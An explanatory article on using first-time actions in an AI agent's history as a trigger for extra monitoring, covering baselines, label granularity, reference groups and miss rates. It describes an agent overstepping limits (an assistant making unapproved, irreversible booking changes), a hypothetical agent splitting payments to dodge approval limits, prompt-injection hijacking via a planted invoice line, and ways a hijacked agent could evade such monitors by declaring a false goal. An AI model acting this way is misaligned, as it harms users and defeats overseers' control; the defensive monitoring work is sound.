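# Using novelty in an AI agent's own action history as a trigger for extra scrutiny

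## What a novelty trigger is and where the idea comes from

A novelty trigger is a rule for supervising an AI agent under which any action that isn't in the agent's recorded history gets a closer look. An agent here is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client, a database or a browser. The idea is older than language models. Banks have long held unusual payments for review, and companies use software that profiles their employees to detect when someone else is using an employee's account.

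An AI agent that pays a company's invoices might read the bills suppliers email, look up the matching purchase orders in a database, enter the payments at the bank and email a confirmation. Suppose the company has logged 10,000 of the agent's tool calls, and one day the agent sends a file to a web domain that doesn't appear in the log. A new supplier may want its paperwork uploaded there, or someone may have hidden an instruction in an invoice, and the file may contain every supplier's bank details. The supervisor can't tell which from the log, but the new domain distinguishes this call from the others, which is a reason to choose it if there is time to check only one call that day.

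### Record, baseline, test, scrutiny

The method has four parts, the first of which is recording the agent's actions. An agent acts through tool calls. It writes out a tool's name and arguments (for a payment, the account, amount and reference), ordinary software executes the request, and the result goes back to the agent, which then chooses its next step. *TraceAegis* (2025), which presents an early research system for spotting anomalies in agents, defines the agent as a policy, a function from the history of interactions to the next action, where an action is either a tool call or a signal that the task is finished. The agent's trace is the ordered record of its calls, with their arguments and results. The trace also shows each action's destination, the party or system it reaches, such as a web domain, bank account, email address or database.

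A novelty trigger can respond only to calls that appear in the trace, and recording them is hard. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that agents' logs grow very large, much of their content is repetitive or loosely structured, and tools may operate outside what the operator monitors.

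The overseer uses the trace to make a baseline, a summary of past behaviour to compare new actions against. A pure novelty trigger needs only a list of the distinct values of the feature the overseer watches, such as the domain a file is sent to, without counts or averages. If f(a) is the value of that feature for call a, then the baseline after n calls a₁, …, aₙ is the set B = {f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)}, and the next call is a first-time event if f(aₙ₊₁) is not in B. The invoice agent's 10,000 calls might reduce to a list of three hundred domains.

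*New terms rules*, a documentation page from the security software company Elastic, describes a working version of the test. One sample rule runs every five minutes and raises an alert if a program that has just started on a computer had not appeared in the previous 30 days of logs. A rule can also check a combination of up to three fields. Another sample looks for a user and a computer that have not appeared together in 14 days, even if both are familiar separately. Similarly, the invoice agent may have emailed a certain supplier hundreds of times and uploaded hundreds of files to the company's own archive, but its first upload to that supplier is still a new combination of action and recipient.

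Elastic warns that a short history window makes ordinary values look new, so the length of the history matters. The choice of whose history to use also matters. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls for a separate baseline for each agent in its security guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*. It says that a coding agent and a document-search agent have very different normal patterns, and that generic thresholds either raise false alarms or miss things. Elsewhere, AWS suggests first collecting two to four weeks of measurements, including how often the agent selects each tool.

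A first-time event then gets extra scrutiny, which can be any added check on an action, from fuller logging to a pause until a human approves. This saves money because a cheap test runs on every event and an expensive one runs only on the few that the first test flags. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes the same layering for a commercial product. The trigger only selects events for the closer check, which then has to determine whether the upload was wrong.

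### Hijacked agents, misaligned agents and the limits of lists

Overseers worry about two sorts of bad agent. The first is a hijacked agent, which an outsider has turned to their own ends, typically by planting instructions in text that the agent will read. This technique is usually called indirect prompt injection, and the hidden line in the invoice is an example. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. This result does not show how likely a single attack is to succeed, and the models differed sharply in how many attacks got through.

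A misaligned agent pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend, without an outsider's interference. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, describes a small Australian case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not undo. Nothing in the account suggests that an attacker was involved. An invoice agent told to clear a backlog could go wrong in a similar way by splitting large payments so that each stayed below the limit for human approval.

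Reading everything the agent does to catch either sort would take a person about 167 hours, or four working weeks, for 10,000 calls at one minute each. The six agencies state that agent processes "can outpace human monitoring capability". A list of forbidden actions written beforehand would miss some cases, because the agencies expect agents to chain tools in sequences that nobody anticipated, and attackers keep inventing new methods. Lists of suspicious actions can also flag legitimate work. In a week of data from June 2026, the security company Sophos found that AI agents working on customers' Windows machines were setting off blocking rules meant for intruders, because some of what an agent ordinarily does looks just like an attack.

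Access controls do not close the gap. In a scenario from the six agencies that resembles the invoice agent case, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Every step runs under the agent's own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate. The attack may still be detectable because the agent's actions differ from what it did before. A novelty trigger looks for that difference without anyone having to describe the attack in advance.

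### How to measure a detector

Suppose 10 of the invoice agent's 10,000 calls are bad, and a detector flags 8 of the bad calls and 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Five measures describe this case.

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are bad. Here it is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.
- Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags: 100 of 9,990, or about 1%.
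- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The company's staff open 108 alerts and find 8 real ones, so it is about 7%.
- AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one: how often, say, the upload of stolen bank details gets a higher score than a routine payment. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

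For a detector that only answers yes or no, with ties counted as half, AUROC is the average of the recall and one minus the false-positive rate, which here is about 0.90. This high AUROC is compatible with the detector's low precision because precision depends heavily on how common bad calls are, while AUROC does not. If 1,000 of the 10,000 calls were bad and the detector had the same recall and false-positive rate, it would raise 800 correct alerts and 90 false ones, and precision would rise to 90%. Interpreting a reported score therefore requires knowing how common bad cases were in the test. It also requires knowing what counted as a case, since some studies score single calls and others score whole runs of the agent.

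Precision can also exceed recall by just as wide a margin. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a simple flag that guesses which tools change something in the world by looking for fourteen words, such as "send", "delete" or "transfer", in the tools' names. The flag had a precision of 0.957 and a recall of 0.440 against an AI assistant's labels for the same tools. It was nearly always right about the tools it picked out, but it missed more than half of those it should have found.

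### What a first-time event is not

Security products alert on several kinds of unusual events, and people tend to call them all anomalies. The invoice agent's case makes the differences clear.

| Kind of alert | What sets it off | Example from the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| First-time event | A value or combination absent from the baseline | A file goes to a domain the agent has never contacted |
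| Rare event | Something present in the history, but seldom | A payment in a currency the agent uses twice a year |
| Unusual volume | Familiar actions in unfamiliar numbers | Four hundred ordinary payments in an hour instead of forty |
| Known attack | A match with a list of bad addresses, files or patterns | A file goes to a domain on a list of criminal servers |

Microsoft's data dictionary for Sentinel, its security-monitoring service, lists separate fields for first-time actions, uncommon actions, bursts of similar operations, and known threats. Sentinel uses 180 days of history to judge whether a user has performed an action for the first time, 10 days to judge whether the action is uncommon for that user, and 7 days to detect bursts. It identifies known threats using outside intelligence about internet addresses. "First time" therefore always means first within some period. Under a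 180-day window, an invoice agent that files a tax form once a year would be recorded as doing so for the first time every year.

Each kind of alert misses things that another catches. A list of known attacks needs no history, so it works on an agent's first day, but an attack that is not on the list goes through. A first-time rule can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but will miss one that stays within familiar tools and destinations. If a hijacker made the invoice agent pay four hundred genuine suppliers twice, probably only a volume rule would catch it. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection* documents a small agent monitor that has separate alert categories for this reason. An agent that makes 18 tool calls an hour against an average of 5 triggers a frequency alert, and one that touches an unknown tool or file path triggers a scope alert. Elastic's *Choose the right rule type* likewise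 recommends a different rule for each question, and machine learning for deviations that nobody can define exactly.

Products often blend novelty with rarity. Microsoft's risk monitor for agents flags access to resources that an agent "doesn't usually access", which covers both rare and new access. In an example Microsoft gives from Sentinel, an alert about a command to create a login on an Amazon cloud account combined several flags: the user's first use of the command, the user's first connection from that country, and client software uncommon in the organisation. A combined score may work better than any one flag, but its results show little about how much the first-time flags contributed.

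### From user profiles to agent profiles

The basic design goes back to computer scientist Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Her model keeps a profile of each user's past activity, matches every new entry in the computer's audit log with the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. Denning assumed that someone who breaks into an account will use it differently from its owner. The model doesn't depend on any particular machine, security hole or type of intrusion, so it can be applied to agents almost unchanged.

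In the 1990s most intrusion detectors searched for the signatures of known attacks rather than for unusual behaviour, though some early systems combined the two ideas. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a prototype that summarised each user's activity on the laboratory's network in a weekly profile and compared the profiles with rules that experts had written.

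Profiling came back in the early 2010s under the name user behaviour analytics. IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics* attributes this to threats that worked through legitimate accounts, which network perimeter defences could not stop and signatures missed. Avivah Litan and Mark Nicolett, analysts at the research firm Gartner, defined the market in an August 2014 guide, which covered insider threats, targeted attacks and financial fraud, according to Veriato's *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics*. Gartner coined the longer name "user and entity behavior analytics" in 2015, according to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* The entities were servers, routers and connected devices, so a profile no longer had to describe a person.

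Vendors then extended behaviour analytics to AI agents. In September 2025 the security company Exabeam released what it calls the first behaviour analytics for agents, and its list of agent anomalies includes "first-time tool or connector use". Google announced its own anomaly detection for agents in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. In May, the six agencies recommended that operators use rules or behavioural baselines to identify unusual patterns and trigger alerts or pauses.

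Unlike the users of 1987, agents work in chains of steps, and this affects the design. Exabeam argues that the pattern of steps is usually what is suspicious, rather than any single step. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents a detector based on this view for agents with structured, repeatable workflows. The detector compiles traces already verified as harmless into a finite automaton, a map of states and the permitted moves between them. The automaton fixes the sequences of tools the agent may use, the context for each call and the bounds on its arguments. If an invoice agent pays before looking up the purchase order, that sequence counts as new, even though the agent has made both calls thousands of times.

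## What counts as new, and new for whom

No two calls are alike in every respect, since even identical payments happen at different times, so the overseer has to choose which differences count as new. If an invoice agent that has always looked up the purchase order before paying now pays first, that counts as new only if the overseer records the sequence of the agent's calls and not just which tools it uses. The overseer also has to choose whose past calls to compare with, which could be those of this one agent or of every agent that runs on the same model.

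### Five descriptions of one email

A description function f gives each action a label, such as the domain a file went to in the earlier example, and the overseer looks for that label in the baseline. If f gives every action the same label, nothing is new after the first action, but if the label includes the time to the millisecond, every action is new.

Suppose an attacker has taken over a mailbox at Northgate, a supplier the invoice agent writes to every week. A line hidden in an invoice makes the agent email Northgate a spreadsheet of every supplier's bank details. Here is that email at five levels of description.

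| Level | Label of the email | In the baseline? | A harmless action the same rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Send email | Yes, thousands of times | First use of a newly installed currency converter |
| Tool and destination | Send email to Northgate | Yes, every week | The first email to any new supplier |
| Argument pattern | Send email to a supplier, spreadsheet attached | No | The first statement of account in spreadsheet form |
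| Pair of consecutive calls | Look up in database, then send email | Yes, whenever an order number is missing | Two payments in a row, after two invoices arrive together |
| Longer sequence | Read email, four lookups, send email | No | Any run with an unusual number of lookups |

A rule that checks only for new tool names or destinations misses the theft, because the agent sends email all day and has long corresponded with Northgate. A rule that checks for new argument patterns catches it, because the agent has attached only PDF files until now. Adding the previous call to the label doesn't help, because the agent often looks up an order and then emails the supplier to ask for a missing order number. The longest label is new, but so are the longest labels of many harmless runs.

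A description g is finer than a description f if any two actions with the same g-label also have the same f-label. For example, "tool and destination" is finer than "tool name". If an action is new under f, no past action shares its f-label, so none can share its g-label, and the action is also new under g. With the same history, a finer description can therefore add alerts but not remove them, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate can fall. Pairs of tool names are not finer than "tool and destination" because they leave out the destination, so the two rules catch different things and an overseer could sensibly run both.

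Longer sequences also increase the number of possible labels. An agent with 12 tools has 12 possible tool names, 144 possible pairs and 248,832 possible sequences of five calls. A log of 10,000 calls contains at most 9,996 different sequences of five, about 4% of the possible ones. If the agent picked its tools at random, almost every sequence of five would be new.

### How much agents vary when nothing is wrong

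An agent's tool choices vary between runs of the same task, though they aren't random. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models ten times on each of the same 200 questions. The questions required combining facts from several documents, and the agents had only three tools: one to search for titles, one to fetch a text and one to submit the answer. Over ten runs of a question, agents took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B. The other two models fell in between.

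If the baseline consists of whole runs and starts empty, each distinct action sequence counts as new once, the first time it appears. The first run is therefore always new. Among the nine later runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 1.3 new sequences on average (14%) and Llama 3.1 70B produced 3.2 (36%), although nobody had attacked these agents and each had already worked on the same question at least once.

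The models were less accurate on questions where their sequences varied more. They answered 82–87% of questions correctly where they used at most two sequences, and 41–65% where they used four or more. Mehta finds that the difficulty of the questions explains much of this gap. An unfamiliar sequence may therefore mean that the agent is struggling, which is useful to know, but it would be a false alarm for an overseer looking for hijacked agents.

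Some parts of an action vary more than others. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Yagubyan compared two runs' tool sequences by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer one, and subtracting the result from 1. This similarity averaged 0.87. Argument overlap, the share of the values used by either run at a given step that both runs used, averaged 0.69, partly because steps where the tools differed lowered it. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

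A label that contains the exact text of a message will almost always be new. Labels that contain exact arguments are little better, because "Alice" and "alice" count as different values even when the contact search ignores capitalization. Arguments vary more when requests are vague. On tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", argument overlap was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on other tasks.

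Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict whether a run succeeded, whereas variation in the choice of tools did. A novelty trigger should still consider arguments, because these tasks had no attacker, and in a fraudulent payment the account number may be the only thing that is wrong. The trigger should probably record some arguments exactly and others only roughly. For the invoice agent, the label could keep the recipient's account, replace the amount with a range and the attachment with its file type, and drop the wording of the email. Detectors built from agent traces, such as *TraceAegis*, also generalise over individual runs in this way.

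Yagubyan also suggests a lightweight monitor that compares only the first two calls of a run with a reference, since 60% of the differences between runs began there. This may catch unreliable agents, but it is less suited to detecting hijacking, because an agent often reads the planted text several steps into its task and makes its usual calls until then.

### Short windows of behaviour

Security researchers faced the same problem with ordinary programs in the 1990s, and found that short stretches of behaviour repeat even when whole runs don't. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) monitored system calls, which are a running program's requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. They expected almost any complete run to contain a previously unrecorded series of calls, but the order of calls over short stretches was very regular.

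Their method slides a window along the record of a normal run and notes, for each call, which calls came from one to k places later. They illustrate it with k = 3 and a run of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap makes a file or a block of memory available to the program, and getrlimit returns the limit on how much of a resource the program may use.) This run produces the following baseline.

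| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | – |

The first row has two entries in the first column because the run opens a file twice, and a different call follows each time. Now suppose a later run is identical except that its fourth call is open instead of mmap. The method checks every pair of calls up to three places apart and finds four that are not in the table:

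- open, with another open three places later
- read, with open two places later
- open, with another open immediately after it
- open, with getrlimit two places later

A run of L calls has k(L − (k + 1)/2) such pairs, or 18 when L = 8 and k = 3. Four mismatches out of 18 is 22%.

A stricter rule would store whole windows of four calls. The altered run has five such windows, and four contain the changed call, so 80% of the windows would be new. The pairwise table is coarser because it accepts any window in which each pair has occurred before at the right distance, even if the pairs never all occurred in the same window.

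Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They wrote 112 test messages to cover as many normal variations as they could think of, such as long messages, forwarded mail and mail that bounced. With windows of six calls, more than 1.5 million system calls produced a baseline of only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new patterns appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. Other programs behaved quite differently from sendmail, with 5–32% of their pairs missing from its baseline.

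Successful attacks stood out less. With the longest windows (eleven calls), 0.3% to 5.3% of the pairs in an attacked run were new. A forwarding loop, in which two misconfigured accounts keep sending each other the same message, scored 2.3%, higher than some of the attacks. A threshold low enough to catch every attack in the study would also flag the loop, and the score alone could not distinguish them. The study also provides little evidence about false alarms in daily use, because Forrest and colleagues built the baseline from artificial messages and had not yet tried it on a working mail server.

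The method may not carry over fully to language-model agents. Forrest and colleagues expected local order to be stable because most programs have fixed code, with system calls at fixed places in it. A language model has no such places and chooses each call afresh. Yagubyan's 0.87 suggests that routine office work is still fairly regular, but the invoice agent's baseline would probably take longer to fill than sendmail's. The 1996 method also ignores arguments, so it could not take into account the spreadsheet attached to the Northgate email. It would flag that email only if the order of the calls around it was unusual.

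### Whose history to compare with

Each of these baselines covered one program, in one version and configuration, at one site. Forrest and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because an attack that looks normal at one site may look new at another. Agents allow more choices of baseline, because many copies can run on one model, serve different people and do different jobs.

For any group G of agents or runs, let B_G be the set of labels of all its past actions. If G is part of a larger group H, every label in B_G is also in B_H, so anything new for H is also new for G. Widening the group, like coarsening the description, can therefore only remove alerts. The two choices are partly interchangeable. For example, keeping a separate baseline for each user has the same effect as keeping one baseline and adding the user's name to every label.

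| Whose history | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model: all agents that run on it | Plenty of data from the first day | Actions that are routine for some other agent, such as a coding agent's system commands |
| Deployment: one installed agent with its tools and instructions | Actions outside the agent's usual job | A request that is normal from the finance director and odd from a temporary clerk |
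| User: the person the agent works for | Unusual use of the agent by one person | An attack that repeats something this person often orders |
| Task type | Actions that don't belong to the present job | Almost anything, if the task carries the wrong label |
| Session: the current run so far | A sudden change of course | An attack that was there from the first step |
| Similar agents | Agents with little history of their own | A fault or an attack that the whole group shares |

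AWS's advice to give each agent its own baseline means judging novelty against the deployment's history, which seems a sensible default for an agent with one job, such as paying invoices. It is harder to apply to a general office assistant that serves 200 people, because their combined history soon contains nearly everything anyone in the company does, so little is new. Splitting the history by user or task brings the alerts back but leaves far fewer actions in each part.

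A person's own sign-in history can be a poor guide to what their agent normally does. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, points out that an agent may choose steps the person never specified and enter systems the person doesn't use directly. Sign-in history is also a poor guide for people who work irregularly. A security leader in healthcare described authorised users who sign in several times in three months and then stay away for half a year or longer, so each return can look suspicious.

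A session baseline has the opposite weakness to a model-wide one. It starts empty, so the first use of every tool in every run counts as new, and the overseer would have to ignore the opening steps or combine the session with a longer record. But it shows when in a run the agent's behavior changed. If the invoice agent has processed thirty invoices with the same four tools, then calls a fifth tool right after opening the next invoice, the overseer knows to read that invoice first.

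### Agents without a usable past

The security chief of a software company gave Pogorelec the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a company can start and discard at will. An agent that exists only for such a job has no history, and it is gone by the time anyone looks at an alert. Baselines keyed to the session or to the agent's own identity are useless for such an agent. The overseer has to group the agent's actions under something that lasts longer, such as its template, which is the set of instructions, tools and launching program it shares with other short-lived agents. A company that starts the same template 500 times a day has a good history after a week. This only works if the log links each action to a template, and Pogorelec reports that a security team may see the network traffic of such an agent and still struggle to tell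 which agent produced it.

A new kind of task is hard to judge by novelty, even when the agent has years of records. Suppose the finance director asks the invoice agent to gather papers for the annual audit. The agent exports the ledger, opens a folder it has never used and writes to the auditors for the first time. All three actions are new to the deployment, so a deployment baseline flags them, even though the director asked for them. A baseline for audit tasks would be empty because the agent has never done one. If another agent has done an audit, its records could supply a comparison. Otherwise the overseer has no relevant history and needs to know what the agent was assigned to do.

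Companies often access a model through a fixed name while the supplier changes the model behind it. After such a change, the invoice agent keeps its instructions, tools and log, but the log now records the previous model's actions. This affects every reference group that includes the agent's own past. The company may not notice the change from the quality of the work, because models with equal success rates can do a task differently. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) shows eleven models that all completed the same household task in a text simulation, some by a shorter route than others. Among Yagubyan's models, the average number of different tool sequences across ten runs of a task ranged from 1.6 to 3.3, so a replacement can raise the alert rate simply because its tool sequences vary more.

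Fujikawa and colleagues also describe a way to estimate such a change without running the new agent. They pass recorded traces to two models and compute the log-probability each model assigns to every recorded action. They then subtract each model's own average, to remove differences in general confidence, and take the root-mean-square difference between the two lists as the distance between the models. Across the 28 pairs among eight models, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how much the models' behaviour differed when run. A company could score its old log with the new model in the same way, provided the supplier discloses the probabilities. A large distance would be a reason to distrust the old baseline for a while, although it wouldn't show which actions will be new.

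The same measurements can inform which agents to treat as similar. Fujikawa and colleagues mapped the distances between 100 models and found that close neighbours tended to act alike, even across model families. Grouping agents by vendor or model size may therefore put together agents that behave differently. The researchers tested the link between distance and behaviour most thoroughly in the household simulation, and its strength varied in other environments. The finding also applies to a model together with its harness, the software that manages the agent's history and planning, so two agents on the same model can still be a poor match.

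When sub-agents start other sub-agents, it is harder to decide whose history an action belongs to. The invoice agent might start a sub-agent to check a supplier's tax status, which starts another to search a public register. If the log attributes every action to the invoice agent, web searches become part of its baseline, and a search it later makes itself won't count as new. If the log treats each sub-agent as separate, each starts with an empty history. A middle course is to record the chain and include it in the action's label, for example "register search, started by a tax check, started by the invoice agent". The history under that label then remains available after the sub-agents have ended.

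These difficulties probably explain some of the answers in a survey that Abnormal AI, a security company, published on 5 November 2026. Geller (2026) reports in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* that 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. Pogorelec reports that nearly half called their organisations "not at all effective" at setting and maintaining such baselines, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. Roughly half kept baselines for agents at all, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

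Abnormal AI, the vendor behind this survey, has an interest in the result, since the announcements on its *News & Press* page include products for monitoring AI agents. Respondents were also giving opinions about their own organisations, and the survey did not test whether their baselines catch anything. Oddly, very few people chose the middle of the scale. The confident ones may run agents with narrow, repetitive jobs, or they may mean something less demanding by a baseline. About 72% also thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts, which include agents, than from people. This is hard to reconcile with the 46%.

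### The cold start

Every baseline starts empty, so at first every action is new. This is the cold-start problem. An overseer can send all the early actions for scrutiny, which defeats the purpose of a trigger, or can switch the trigger off while the baseline fills, for instance during the two to four weeks of measurement that AWS suggests. Switching it off leaves the agent unguarded when its operators know least about it. It also makes whatever happens in those weeks part of the baseline, so if the agent were hijacked during that time, its uploads to a criminal's server would count as familiar from then on.

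Forrest and colleagues avoided this by generating a history. They listed the ways in which normal mail can vary, produced messages of each kind and added any new patterns to the baseline until hardly any appeared. A company could similarly run an agent on a few hundred realistic invoices in a test environment, where it can't do any damage, and have someone check the traces. The baseline will lack variations that nobody listed, and people who write test invoices may not think of the supplier who sends photographs of handwritten bills. Forrest and colleagues thought a mixture of artificial and local records would probably work best.

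*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for supervising agents while they run, which compares an agent's behaviour only with past behaviour in pursuit of the same goal. For each goal, it keeps a baseline of how often the agent used each tool, how often each type of event occurred and what the sequences looked like. Exporting the ledger would then be normal under the goal "prepare the audit" but stand out under "pay this week's invoices". When a goal has no history yet, MI9 uses a baseline from similar goals. If there are none, it starts with cautious thresholds and refines them as data come in, falling back on general anomaly detection while data are too scarce for that.

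An agent that can declare its own goal could make unusual actions look normal. A hijacked invoice agent could say it was now preparing an audit, and without a check, MI9 would compare its export with a baseline in which exports are ordinary. Wang and colleagues therefore have the system check a declared change of goal against the agent's behaviour and outside context before adopting a new baseline, and keep watching for manipulation of the goals. They don't explain in detail what outside evidence would be enough, but one candidate is a work order from the finance director that the agent cannot edit.

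MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the recent mix of events has moved from these baselines, rather than applying a pure novelty test. For an old distribution P, a recent one Q and their average M, the divergence is ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no events.

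A single first-time event hardly changes the divergence. If one of the last hundred calls goes to a tool absent from the baseline, and the other 99 keep their old proportions, the divergence is about 0.005. Chance alone would produce around 0.02 in a hundred calls spread over a dozen tools. A simple list of the tools used under each goal would catch the new call at once. The divergence is more useful for gradual shifts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose position sizes keep departing from their usual pattern while its stated goal stays the same.

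Borrowing has a drawback that follows from the rule about groups, since adding other agents' labels to a baseline can only make more actions familiar. If the invoice agent starts with a payroll agent's history, changing an employee's bank details won't count as new, even though the invoice agent has no reason to make that change. One remedy would be to keep the borrowed labels separate from the agent's own. An action new to the agent but common among similar agents might then get fuller logging, while an action new to all of them might get a stricter check.

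Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 scenarios and report that it detected 99.81% of the violations. Language models wrote the scenarios and traces and judged the results. The 99.81% figure covers all six parts of MI9, including fixed rules about approvals and permissions, so it can't be credited to the goal-based baselines. They calculated the false-positive rate by dividing false alarms by the number of detections instead of harmless cases, so it can't be used to work out how often a well-behaved agent would trigger an alert. They did not separately test how an agent with a borrowed baseline fares in its first weeks.

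## How often a well-behaved agent does something new

A well-behaved agent keeps producing first-time events after the cold start ends. After a year of paying invoices, it will still meet suppliers it has never paid and banks it has never sent money to. Most of its calls go to the same few destinations, but the rest are spread over many destinations that each come up once or twice, and some of these will be missing from the log however long it grows. An overseer can use the log to estimate how many first-time events to expect, and then work out how many of the resulting alerts will be false.

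### What agents' logs look like

A few tools account for most of the calls that working agents make. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 432,510 tool calls that coding agents made for 43 developers over about eight months of everyday work. Three of 54 tools accounted for more than 80% of calls in Anthropic's Claude Code, and three of 31 accounted for 95% in OpenAI's Codex. *GenericAgent* (2026) tested Claude Code separately and found that four of its dozens of tools made up 92% of calls. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes one company's agent platform, where a single database query tool accounted for 877 of 1,624 calls in 78 days.

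The TraceLab counts also give an upper limit on how often a tool name can be new. A developer's agent can use a given tool for the first time only once, so the 37 Claude Code users had at most 37 × 54 = 1,998 first uses among 142,388 calls, or 1.4%. For the 22 Codex users, the limit is 682 first uses among 290,122 calls, or 0.24%. The true rates are probably well below these limits, since few developers will have used every tool.

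Tool names hide most of the variety, though. The most common tool in both products runs commands on the developer's computer, and one call might list a folder while the next uploads it to a stranger's server. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) therefore recommends interpreting these calls by the commands they run. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted the destinations that working agents reach, or how often they reach one for the first time. The public TraceLab data can't provide these counts, because Zhu and colleagues removed the text of tool inputs and outputs to protect privacy. For now, overseers have to measure the rate on their own agents.

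### The Good–Turing estimate

The standard way to do this comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it as part of their work on German ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) puts the problem in terms of an urn: after drawing some coloured balls, what is the chance that the next one has a colour not yet drawn? If N is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of labels that have occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

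P(next event is new) ≈ N₁ / N.

If we remove one call from the log at random, its label will be missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. The chance of picking such a call is N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of labels that occurred once and N is the number of calls. If the order of the calls doesn't matter, the next call has about the same chance of having a new label.

On average, the estimate N₁/N is slightly too high, by at most 1/N. If label x has probability pₓ on each call, the chance that it is absent from N calls and then appears on the next is pₓ(1 − pₓ)ᴺ. The true chance of something new is, on average, the sum of these terms over all labels. The average value of N₁/N is the same sum with an exponent of N − 1 instead of N, which makes it slightly larger.

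If 40 of the invoice agent's 300 destinations appear only once in its 10,000 calls, the chance that the next call goes somewhere new is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. This is lower than the 3% average over the whole history (300/10,000), which includes the cold start. A company that runs 500 such agents, each with its own baseline and making 200 calls a day, should expect about 400 first-time events a day. Checking them at one minute each would take six hours and forty minutes a day, even if no agent misbehaved.

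The estimate can be poor when much of an agent's activity consists of rare labels. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case expected squared error between 0.6080/N and 0.6179/N. For 10,000 calls, the typical error would be about 0.8 percentage points, twice the invoice agent's estimate of 0.4%. But the invoice agent has few once-only destinations, so it is far from the worst case and its typical error is probably nearer 0.1 percentage points.

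Login records from ordinary computers show how much the rate can vary within one organisation. In *Modelling Dynamic Network Evolution as a Pitman-Yor Process* (2019), Sanna Passino and Heard counted how many logins each machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory received and how many different computers those logins came from. The last column applies the Good–Turing estimate to some of their counts.

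| Machine | Logins received (N) | Different sources | Sources seen once (N₁) | Chance that the next source is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U7 | 138,286 | 2,700 | 350 | 0.25% |
| C5716 | 113,987 | 3,401 | 144 | 0.13% |
| C1438 | 136,743 | 394 | 72 | 0.05% |
| C423 | 2,426,512 | 2,705 | 166 | 0.007% |

U7 and C423 have received logins from almost the same number of sources, but the next login to U7 is 37 times as likely to come from a new one.

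Sanna Passino and Heard also fitted a model, the Pitman–Yor process, that predicts how the rate falls as the log grows. After n events with K different labels, the chance of a new label is (α + dK)/(α + n), with α and d fitted to the log. For C1438, α is 27.4 and d is 0.113, which again gives 0.05%. When d is above zero, the number of different labels grows roughly in proportion to nᵈ, so the chance of a new one shrinks in proportion to nᵈ⁻¹ and never reaches zero. Ten times as many logins would make new sources at C1438 about eight times rarer. If d were 0.5, they would become only about three times rarer, so a longer log would help much less.

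### When the log is a poor guide

The Good–Turing estimate, in the usual formulation set out in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), assumes that all the events are a random sample from one unknown distribution. But an agent's work changes over time. If the company opens an office in Brazil, the invoice agent will meet dozens of new suppliers in a month, and no one could have predicted them from the old log.

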